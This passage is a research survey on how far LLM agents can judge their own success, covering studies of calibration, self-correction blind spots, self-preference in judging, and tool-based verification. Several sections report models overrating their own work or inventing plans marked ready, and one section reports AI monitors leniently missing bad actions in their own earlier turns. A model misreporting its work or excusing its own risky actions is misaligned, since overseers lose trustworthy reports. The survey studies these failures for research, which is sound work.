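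A developer can get a uniform shift more cheaply with Platt scaling, which uses past results to convert the stated confidence *s* into a corrected probability:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha s + \beta)}}$$

Fitting the constants α and β to the recorded successes and failures reduced GPT's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug-finding prompt reduced it only to 0.30 and raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

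However, the correction does not improve discrimination. As long as α is positive, patches with higher stated confidence also get higher corrected confidence, so the ranking of the patches and the AUROC stay the same. Since the AUROC was 0.58, the fitted curve was probably almost flat, giving every patch a probability close to GPT's overall success rate of 35%.

### A good average and a bad guide

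Estimates like these are useful only for some purposes. Suppose two models each write 100 bug fixes, of which 30 work. Model A gives every fix a 30% chance of working. Model B gives 34 of its fixes a 90% chance, and 27 of them work. It gives the other 66 a 70% chance, and 3 of them work.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Working fixes predicted | 30 | 77 |
| Working fixes in fact | 30 | 30 |
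| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Working fixes among 34 accepted | about 10 | 27 |

Model A is better for budgeting. If redoing a failed fix takes a person two hours, Model A's estimates correctly imply 140 hours of work, while Model B's imply about 46. But Model A's estimates don't help decide which fixes to accept and which to escalate to a person. Accepting an arbitrary 34 fixes would let through about 24 bad ones, compared with 7 if the harness accepts the 34 that Model B rates highest.

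*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) warns against relying on a single confidence figure. For example, Model A has a better (lower) Brier score than Model B, 0.21 against 0.37, even though Model A cannot tell its successes from its failures.

Recent progress has mostly been the kind Model A represents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The *Key Findings* page of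 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the Princeton project that publishes these results, describes discrimination as stagnating.

According to the project's *Benchmark: GAIA* page, the most accurate agent answered 79.2% of questions correctly but had an AUROC of only 0.57, while an agent with 33.2% accuracy had an AUROC of 0.80. An agent can do well on both measures, though. One with 68.5% accuracy had an AUROC of 0.80 and a calibration error of just 0.03.

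Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score, where lower is better, for their overall measure of predictability. The most accurate agent scored about 0.20, but would have scored 0.165 if it had answered "79%" every time. The next two most accurate agents would also have scored better by giving a constant answer. Some of the low AUROC figures may partly reflect the scoring method. The paper's formula gives no credit for ties, so if the software follows it, agents that keep repeating the same number lose credit.

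Bad answer keys can also distort measurements of calibration, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and when Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, calibration improved markedly. Some of the overconfidence reported in other studies may also come from bad answer keys.

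### When the model decides for itself

A harness can compensate for poor calibration by using its own threshold, but this is harder when the model makes the decision. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. They switched off extended reasoning so that models couldn't use it to solve a task before predicting the result. Every model was overconfident, though most had an AUROC better than chance. Among the Llama, GPT and Claude families, only Claude models became better at prediction as they became more capable.

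Barkan and colleagues then offered the models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, and the model could decline. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. The expected profit per offer is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of solvable tasks accepted}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of unsolvable tasks accepted})$$

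A model that accepts every task breaks even on average, as does one that accepts half of them at random. To profit, a model has to accept solvable tasks more often than unsolvable ones.

The models saw the result of each contract they accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon cut its acceptance rate to about half, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. It could already distinguish to some extent between tasks it would complete and tasks it would fail, but its inflated estimates had at first led it to accept too many. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Most of the models' choices were consistent with the probabilities they gave, so the poor decisions came from the estimates. After losing money on about half the tasks, every model still predicted it would succeed more than half the time.

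### Confidence during and after a long run

In their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems, and asked them after every tool call to estimate their chance of success. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Only four of the ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

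The best evidence for self-assessment comes from web research tasks. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on three sets of hard questions that required searching. The agent gave its confidence at every step. Its confidence at the end of the run had an average AUROC of 0.85, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92 across models and question sets. Halfway through, the AUROC was no higher than 0.60.

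Li and colleagues attribute the difference to agents changing direction. In 87% of runs on one set of questions, the agent abandoned a line of search at least once, so an early estimate often concerned a path that the agent later dropped. Agents switched less often on command-line tasks, where actions leave lasting changes. On those tasks, the AUROC for three models was between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end.

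These agents were overconfident too. Their average confidence at the end of a run was 65%, with a calibration error of 0.34, but ranking runs by their confidence was still useful. When Li and colleagues flagged every research run that ended with confidence below 90%, they caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. Restarting the flagged runs raised accuracy more than pausing to reflect mid-run, for a similar number of steps.

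These results are much better than those of Kaddour and colleagues, for several possible reasons. The research agents judged runs they had just carried out, with everything they had read still in the prompt, while Kaddour's judge was a fresh agent that received a patch. A failed search may also be easier to recognise than a bad patch, because the agent can see that no page matches the question, whereas a patch that will fail a hidden test may look complete. The agents on command-line tasks had also run commands and seen the output, which is external feedback. No experiment here tests these explanations separately.

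Run length may also account for part of the result. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses a dummy predictor whose confidence score falls with each step, regardless of what the agent does. Because failed attempts tend to differ in length from successful ones, this predictor can match or beat a real confidence signal when all steps are pooled. Lin and colleagues ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

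A developer also can't work out the chance of success by combining confidence in individual steps. Suppose an agent must get all ten steps of a task right, and it correctly gives each step a 95% chance. If the errors are independent, about 60% of runs will succeed. If the errors all occur in the same runs, 95% will succeed, and if no run has more than one error, only 50% will. Lin and colleagues found that errors within a run are related, so multiplying the step probabilities gives the wrong answer.

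Some of the missing information may exist inside the model without reaching its output. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compares two predictors of success for a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. One uses the probabilities of the words the model writes. The other is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. On Python tasks, the word probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.02 after correction but an AUROC of 0.56, much like Model A. The probe had an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.03. The AUROC gap was wider on database queries, with 0.84 for the probe and 0.62 for the word probabilities. A probe needs labelled successes and failures for training. It also needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't usually give to users of their proprietary models.

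### Newer models

Models from 2026 are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports models' predictions of their own success, made before they started two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 predicted most accurately, but it still overestimated its success rate by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points.

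Newer proprietary models err in different directions when they rate their own work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, then rate the results from 0 to 100 without seeing the hidden tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overrated their work by an average of 20 points, and their ratings bore little relation to their actual scores. Of their successors, GPT-5.6 Sol still consistently overrated its work, sometimes giving a score in the mid-90s to a program that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave 86 to two programs that had scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

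Opus 5 averaged 96.8% on these tasks, so it had almost no room to overrate itself, and its low self-estimates might not carry over to harder tasks. The request also didn't define the scale, so a model may not have read it as the share of tests passed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in their main experiments, but asked them to estimate only their running time, not the quality of their work.

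Even Opus 5 had difficulty judging the hardest failures. On the task of rebuilding PHP, a large programming language, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both recognised that the work had gone badly but still rated it at about 70. The actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

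## Why do models miss their own mistakes?

A model might approve an error in its own work that it would catch in someone else's. It might also be biased towards its own writing, or lack the knowledge to see the error in anyone's work. Researchers have tested all three explanations, and the cause matters to developers because each explanation calls for a different fix.

### The same error in a different place

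A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing whether the user, the model or a tool wrote each part. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) used these markers to test whether models treat an error differently when it appears in their own part. Tsui inserted a wrong statement into the model's turn, as if the model had just written it, and let the model continue. For comparison, Tsui put the same statement in the user's message. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the statement was "The answer is 3." The model stopped without correcting the error when it was in its own turn, but corrected the answer to 2 when the error was in the user's message.

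If a model corrects the error in one place and not the other, it has the knowledge to correct it and is failing to use it. Tsui calls the size of this failure the blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

Here *A*<sub>own</sub> is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite an error in its own turn, and *A*<sub>user</sub> is the share when the user's message contains the error. On grade-school maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4 had an *A*<sub>own</sub> of 65.5% and an *A*<sub>user</sub> of 97.4%, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or 33%.

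The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder maths problems with errors that models actually made in their solutions. Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4%, and its blind spot was largest on the trivial questions. It corrected 99.7% of those errors when they appeared in a user's message but only 42.7% when they appeared in its own turn, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

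Tsui then added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn. This cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

| Average accuracy (%) | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so adding "Wait" was always appropriate. The word gave the models the same kind of help as the answer key in the early reflection experiments. The table shows how often adding it leads to a repair, but not how often it would lead a model to abandon a right answer. Without a way to identify wrong answers, a harness would have to add "Wait" to every answer, including the right ones.

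Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the data for ordinary chat models rarely includes text in which a writer makes a mistake and then fixes it. The median example had no words like "wait" or "hold on" in five common training sets for such models, compared with 170 in one set generated by reasoning models. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from another set generated by reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

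Tsui also measured how a model's internal activations differed between errors in its own turn and errors in the user's message, then shifted the activations by that difference while the model processed an error in its own turn. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the GSM8K items rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Whose turn the text is in therefore influences correction, but the shifted model still scored well under half of the 65.2% it reached when the error was in the user's message.

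Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own turn. Many agents now use reasoning models, so this cause probably matters less for them than for the chat models Tsui tested.

### Inserted errors and real ones

Whatever causes a model to make a mistake may also stop it from detecting that mistake. An inserted error may be easier to catch because it may be one the model would never make, such as Claude Sonnet 4 getting 1 + 1 wrong.

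Tsui therefore collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put each model's errors in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch, although some of the successes may be luck, since a second attempt at a problem sometimes works. Moving the text to a user's message led the models to correct most of the inserted errors, but they still missed around nine in ten of the real ones. Tsui also points out that the 64.5% figure is not an estimate of how often models overlook their own mistakes in use.

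In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reject a wrong claim more often when it also appears outside their own reasoning. They inserted a claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 into a model's earlier thoughts and kept the problems on which the model continued without objecting. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these versions significantly increased how often the model identified and rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 53% to 93%.

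Repeating the claim also points the model to it, and that alone might have explained the gain. To check, the researchers repeated it inside the model's own thoughts. For Qwen2.5-72B this added only 7 points, which was not significant. Putting brackets or a neutral label around the claim added 17 to 23 points, and presenting it as a memory entry added 53. A general warning in the prompt that earlier thoughts might contain errors did not help. Qwen flagged the claim in 3% of cases with the warning, compared with 17% after the plain request for an audit.

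But the score counts only explicit objections. Models often worked out the right answer again without mentioning the wrong claim, and moving the claim made no significant difference to final answers. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports a similar difference between how often models find errors and how often they fix them. A Claude model flagged 10% of its errors when asked to detect them but corrected 29% when asked to revise, while GPT-3.5 flagged 82% and corrected 27%. A harness that relies on the reviewer's critique may therefore miss errors that the same model would have fixed by solving the problem again.

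Another test by Chen, Su and colleagues suggests that where a claim appears can also affect answers. On problems that Qwen had previously solved, it adopted a wrong claim 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own thoughts, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside, such as from a memory entry. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory entry as true raised the figure from 3.3% to 70%. Each setting had only 30 problems, and the effect was weak or absent in models that already objected often. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, flagged every error wherever it appeared.

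The same pattern appears when models check actions for safety. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate code and tool use for correctness or risk. The models more often failed to report a bad action when it was in their own previous turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had produced the action did not by itself cause this leniency. Developers often test models used as monitors on fixed examples rather than on the models' own actions, which can make the monitors look more reliable than they are in use.

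### Does a model prefer its own writing?

A model might notice a fault in its own work but still rate the work too highly. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found early evidence of this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They showed models pairs of news summaries in both orders and asked which was better and, separately, which they had written. GPT-4 preferred its own summary in 59% of pairs and the other in 18%. In the rest, its choice depended on the order. It identified its own summary in 54% of pairs and picked the wrong one in 15%.

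The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 on 500 examples to recognise its own summaries. Its recognition rate rose from 27% to 85%, and the share of pairs in which it preferred its own summary rose from 30% to 85%. This suggests that recognition leads to preference. Some of the increase could come from training of any kind, because a control version trained on vowel counts preferred its own summary in 57% of pairs. But that version also preferred the other summary in 37% of pairs, up from 12% before training, mainly because its choices no longer depended on the order of the summaries. The version trained to recognise its own summaries preferred the other summary in only 5.5% of pairs.

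Summaries have no answer key, so GPT-4 may have preferred its own because they were better. Chen, Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) by using maths, factual questions and code. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven others, and the main analysis used pairs in which exactly one answer was right. Models that solved more problems were also better judges. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right 97% of the time.

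But when the model's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. These figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs. If it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in 86% of the other four, it is right about 97% of the times it chooses its own answer, even though it misses most of its mistakes. A judge with high overall accuracy can therefore be of little use for finding its own errors.

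These judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. When they reasoned step by step, they chose their own wrong answers less often, and models trained for long reasoning chose theirs least often.

However, a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, rather than because it favours itself. In that case, it could choose a similar wrong answer from any model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by comparing a judge's votes for its own answers with its votes for another model's answers on questions the judge gets wrong. Only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant, so part of the apparent favouritism was poor judging. Those remaining examples still accounted for about 90% of the total self-preference by the paper's measure.

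*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other models give it. Because all the models rank the same text, a gap between the two ranks can't come from the answer's quality, but it can come from differences in what the models believe. A model with a false belief about a drug will write an answer that reflects it and may then rank that answer highly, even if it cannot identify the author.

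The clearest evidence against favouritism comes from revision. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or including a certain word. Guey and Bougault paired each draft that broke an instruction with an edit that fixed the problem without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new one. Across 85 drafts from four mid-tier models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no sign that models favour their own drafts.

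When authors rejected an edit, their reasons were also mostly about faults. In 38 of 39 cases, the author objected to something specific, such as an added name that spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. In the remaining case, it just preferred the original.

The study can't rule out a bias of less than about 13 points, and the comparison models rejected between 9% and 44% of edits, depending on whose drafts they read. It also gave the model that wrote each draft a ready-made fix, so that model never had to find the fault. The result suggests that models will accept corrections to simple, checkable faults in their own text. They may still favour their own work when they judge style or argument, where earlier studies found the strongest bias. For code, the small cross-check by Kaddour and colleagues also gave little support to favouritism as the main cause.

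### When checking needs the same knowledge

Some answers are easier to check than to find. A completed sudoku grid takes a minute to check, but the puzzle may take an hour to solve. People often assume this is true in general. If it were true of everything a model does, the model could always improve its work by discarding the answers it judged wrong.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains in this way. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the model judge every answer, and kept the ones it rated well. They call the improvement the generation-verification gap:

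$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the kept answers} - \text{accuracy of all answers}$$

In the earlier example, five of the ten bug fixes were right, and the check accepted seven, of which four were right. Accuracy rises from 50% among all the fixes to 57% among the accepted ones, a gap of 7 points. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement, which is 50 points here, giving 14%. A gap of zero means that the model's verdicts don't help in choosing among its answers.

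Song and colleagues tested base models, which have had no chat or reasoning training. On maths, the smallest models mostly had no positive gap. With some ways of asking for a verdict, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing used to train the model, but the absolute gap did not.

On trivia questions, the gap was close to zero at every reported model size. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering its answers changed this by less than a point. Someone who doesn't know which year a battle took place can't check a proposed year by thinking harder. However, *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports experiments with invented facts in which models could verify facts better than they could produce them, much as people recognise names they can't recall. This happened only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training.

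A model has to know how to check an answer, even when checking is easy in principle. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of small sudoku puzzles, and keeping only the solutions it approved raised accuracy to 26%. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing from this filtering. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen checks of maths problems in training but few checks of sudoku, and could not work out the procedure themselves.

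Checking an answer is sometimes harder than finding one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains why the number of acceptable answers matters. If a question has only one right answer, anyone who can find it can check a proposed answer by comparing the two. If it has many, a solver needs to find only one, while a checker has to assess whichever answer it receives. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with clearly different structures, but it can be hard to tell whether two given networks have the same structure. Similarly, a programmer can often choose a fix that is simple to reason about, but a reviewer has to follow the fix that someone else wrote.

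Evidence from difficult mathematics is more encouraging. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models judged each step of their own solutions to open-ended problems, and human experts marked the same steps. Each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when solving the problems. A model that approved every step would have judged only the right steps correctly, so these models must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones. They could find some of their own errors, though this comparison does not show what share they missed.

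### Stronger models make errors that are harder to see

A strong model's errors are harder for a checker to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

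Both Qwen models come from the same company, so similar training may explain part of this drop. But the pattern held for nearly all the judges and in all three subjects. Zhou and colleagues also compared the models on problems that they all sometimes got wrong. Song and colleagues had found the same trend in a smaller experiment, in which a fixed checker helped less as the model it checked became stronger.

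Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of errors models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make slips that a reader can see. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there. When the researchers had another model look for surface errors, it found fewer in stronger models' solutions.

They also found that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which works only if they can solve it. On hard problems, in 39% of the cases where a judge wrongly rejected an answer, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose in step with the judge's ability to solve problems. On hard maths problems, it levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

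When a model judges itself, its errors become harder to see as it improves, and it is likely to repeat them when it solves the problem again. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that reasoning training can strengthen this tendency. Stronger models were worse at checking themselves but better at checking models from other families. This need not conflict with the growth that Song and colleagues found, since their relative measure adjusts for stronger models having fewer errors left to remove, and they tested only base models.

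### Frontier judges and their own wrong programs

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a recent audit by a different Zhang (2026), shows how hard it is to separate these causes. It examines short Python programs that pass a weak set of tests but fail a larger one. Two models from frontier labs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, read and rated these programs alongside correct ones without running any code.

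DeepSeek's ratings separated right programs from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.89, and MiMo's with 0.79, when the programs came from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. On their own programs, the figures were 0.62 and 0.64. Zhang warns against concluding that the models can't recognize their own mistakes, because the two figures for each judge come from different sets of programs. A frontier model's wrong programs may be harder for anyone to spot.

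Zhang therefore had each judge rate the other's programs as well. All four pairings of judge and author scored between 0.59 and 0.64. On DeepSeek's programs, MiMo scored 0.025 lower than DeepSeek, with a 95% interval from 0.090 lower to 0.040 higher. The difficulty seems to depend on the programs more than on the judge, which fits the results of Zhou and colleagues. But Zhang calls the question unresolved. If one judge were better at reading code, that skill could hide a weakness specific to judging its own programs.

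Even the weak scores may overstate how well the judges detect faults. About 80% of the wrong programs had no correct program for the same task to compare with, so a judge could score above chance by recognising which tasks tend to have weak tests, without finding the fault in any particular program. The audit was exploratory and covers two judges and one set of tasks, so it is weak evidence about frontier models in general.

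In a further experiment, Zhang told the judges that a program was their own or another model's, sometimes falsely. The labels had no detectable effect on MiMo's ratings. DeepSeek became relatively harsher on its own wrong programs when the label was true, the opposite of favouritism, but Zhang could not rule out that differences between the two sets of programs explained this.

### Which remedy fits which cause

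If a model overlooks an error because the text is in its own turn, moving the text out of that turn should help. A harness can start a new session, present the edit as someone else's work and ask for a review. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this based on Tsui's results, but does not measure the blind spot directly. More training on examples of correction should also help, though reasoning models have already had a lot of it.

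If a model favours its own writing, the harness should hide who wrote each candidate or have another model judge them. Hiding the name may not be enough if the judge recognises the style. The harness can also ask the judge to reason before giving a verdict, which reduced the bias in experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues.

If a model lacks the knowledge to see an error, starting a new session or hiding who wrote the answer won't supply it. The reviewer needs new evidence, such as a test result or document, or it needs to be a model with different gaps in its knowledge. The evidence on real errors mostly supports this. In Tsui's test, moving such errors into a user's message led models to correct few of them. The judges in Kaddour and colleagues' study were still overconfident, even though each was a fresh agent reading a finished patch.

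In the login example, a model may know that a missing password arrives as a null value but fail to apply this when it writes the edit. A review in a new session could then catch the fault. If the model doesn't know how this system represents a missing password, it will probably approve the edit in the new session too, and only running the null test will reveal the problem.

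## How reliable are checks that use tools?

A test result is external feedback. If an agent sends the login system a null password, the system accepts or rejects the request regardless of how the model judged its edit. But the agent still chooses what to run, decides what output counts as correct, and interprets the result. If it tests only an empty password, the faulty edit will pass. It may also send a null password, expect an error message, and wrongly conclude that a good fix has failed when the system redirects to the login page.

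### Early results with tools

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, consult a tool, write a critique based on the result, and revise the answer. The tool was Google search for factual questions, a Python interpreter for maths, and a scoring service for offensive text. For comparison, they ran the same loop without the tool, so the model had to supply its own evidence.

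Search clearly helped. On one set of factual questions, ChatGPT's share of exactly correct answers rose from 51.8% to 62.0% with search, but only to 55.2% without it. On HotpotQA, it rose from 32.7% to 40.3% with search and to 33.1% without. The interpreter added less. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with it and to 77.0% without it. The scoring service sharply cut the rate of offensive text, but the model revised its text using the same service that produced the final scores.

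*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared programming tasks that came with different amounts of testing. For translating C++ functions into Python, the prompt contained all ten tests for each function, and the model revised its program only if one failed. For short Python problems, the prompt contained one of the three tests, so a program that passed could still be wrong. Accuracy on these two tasks rose by up to 12%. Database queries came with no tests. The model could run its query and see the first two rows of the result, but it had to judge for itself whether they answered the question, and accuracy rose by only 2–3%. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much tests help.

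### Checkers that apply exact rules

The clearest early comparison between a model's judgement and an outside check comes from planning puzzles. In Blocksworld, a solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Each action has preconditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. A program called VAL follows a plan step by step, reports any broken precondition, and checks whether the plan reaches the goal. Researchers call such a checker sound, meaning it never approves an invalid plan.

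*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 of these problems. GPT-4 solved 40 in one attempt, 55 when it critiqued and revised its own plans, and 88 when VAL supplied the feedback. It had approved 38 of the 45 plans that were invalid at the end of the self-critique runs.

That last figure makes GPT-4 look more lenient than it was, because the loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so most of the final plans were ones it had approved. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that when GPT-4 judged 500 Blocksworld plans, it wrongly accepted 19% of the invalid ones. But a loop gives wrong plans repeated chances to pass. If a model proposes five wrong plans and each has a 19% chance of passing,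 the chance that at least one passes is about 65%.

Stechly and colleagues also tried other puzzles. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. A disguised Blocksworld keeps the rules but renames the actions and objects. The table gives the number of problems GPT-4 solved out of 100.

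| | One attempt | Own critique | Sound checker reports first error | 25 fresh attempts, sound checker picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 72 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

In graph colouring, GPT-4's critique failed because it was too strict. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop kept replacing correct answers with worse ones.

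In the last column, the harness repeated the same question, with no feedback, until the checker approved an answer. This did about as well as detailed feedback on three of the four puzzles, although it allowed 25 attempts instead of 15. Most of the benefit on those puzzles came from stopping once the checker approved an answer. The exception was ordinary Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score to 87, compared with 60 when the checker reported only that the plan was wrong.

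Later work shows that a model can sometimes take the place of an external checker. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts that told Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, to go through its plan one action at a time, look up and check the preconditions, and write out the resulting state. Accuracy on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when five critiques voted on each plan. With VAL in the same loop, it was 91.5%. On larger problems, the method reached 79.5%, but only 57.5% when the critique prompt left out the rules and the step-by-step procedure, which was hardly better than the first attempt. The model was following VAL's procedure, which is possible only when someone has written down the rules. Its most common error was still approving a wrong plan.

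Even a checker with exact rules depends on the facts it receives. In İşcan (2026), *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, a small model reads a written requirement and proposes which sensor reading a machine should use, and with which sign. A rule-based gate releases the proposal only if both follow from the text. Given 22 requirements with no valid answer, the model invented a plan for 21 and marked each one ready, but the gate rejected them all. None of the 83 plans the gate released in the main test was wrong, though one of 146 was wrong in later tests. When a fact was missing from the text, the system could ask the user, but the gate could reject a false answer only if it conflicted with the text. When İşcan tried wrong answers on tasks that needed the user's input, the gate released the resulting plan in 169 of 431 cases.

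### Ten agents at the command line

Most tasks do not come with a checker like VAL, so the agent has to devise its own checks. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works by running ten models three times each on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. All ten used the same simple harness, whose instructions did not tell them to test their work.

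A correct final answer doesn't show whether the agent was right from the start or found and fixed an error along the way. Luo and colleagues therefore looked for the first point in each run at which the agent had a complete candidate answer. Three language models read the record of the run, located that point and classified the checks that followed according to whether they exposed an error, exposed none, or gave no usable result. To compare the agent's verdict with the official one, the researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the task and ran the benchmark's official evaluator on the result.

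In one run, the agent had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Its first candidate was a full proof that the official evaluator would have rejected, but the agent could not see the evaluator's verdict. The agent then ran the Coq compiler, which reported that one step did not match its goal. It rewrote the step, compiled the proof again without errors, and stopped. The evaluator accepted the revised proof.

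The averages across the ten models were:

- After producing a complete candidate, agents tried to check it in 99.53% of runs.
- When the candidate was wrong, the checks exposed an error 61.43% of the time.
- When the checks reported an error, the candidate really was wrong 92.65% of the time.
- When the checks found no error, the candidate was right only 51.52% of the time.
- Agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected.

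The agents' checks were still followed by large improvements. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first candidate and the final solution, with a range of 14.6 to 36.5 points. These are the figures for five of the models:

| % | First candidate right | Errors detected | Passes that were right | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
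| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 70 | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21 | 66 | 42 | 33 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 | 49 | 56 | 68 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 50 | 64 | 75 | 79 |
| Average of all ten | 32 | 61 | 52 | 49 | 57 |

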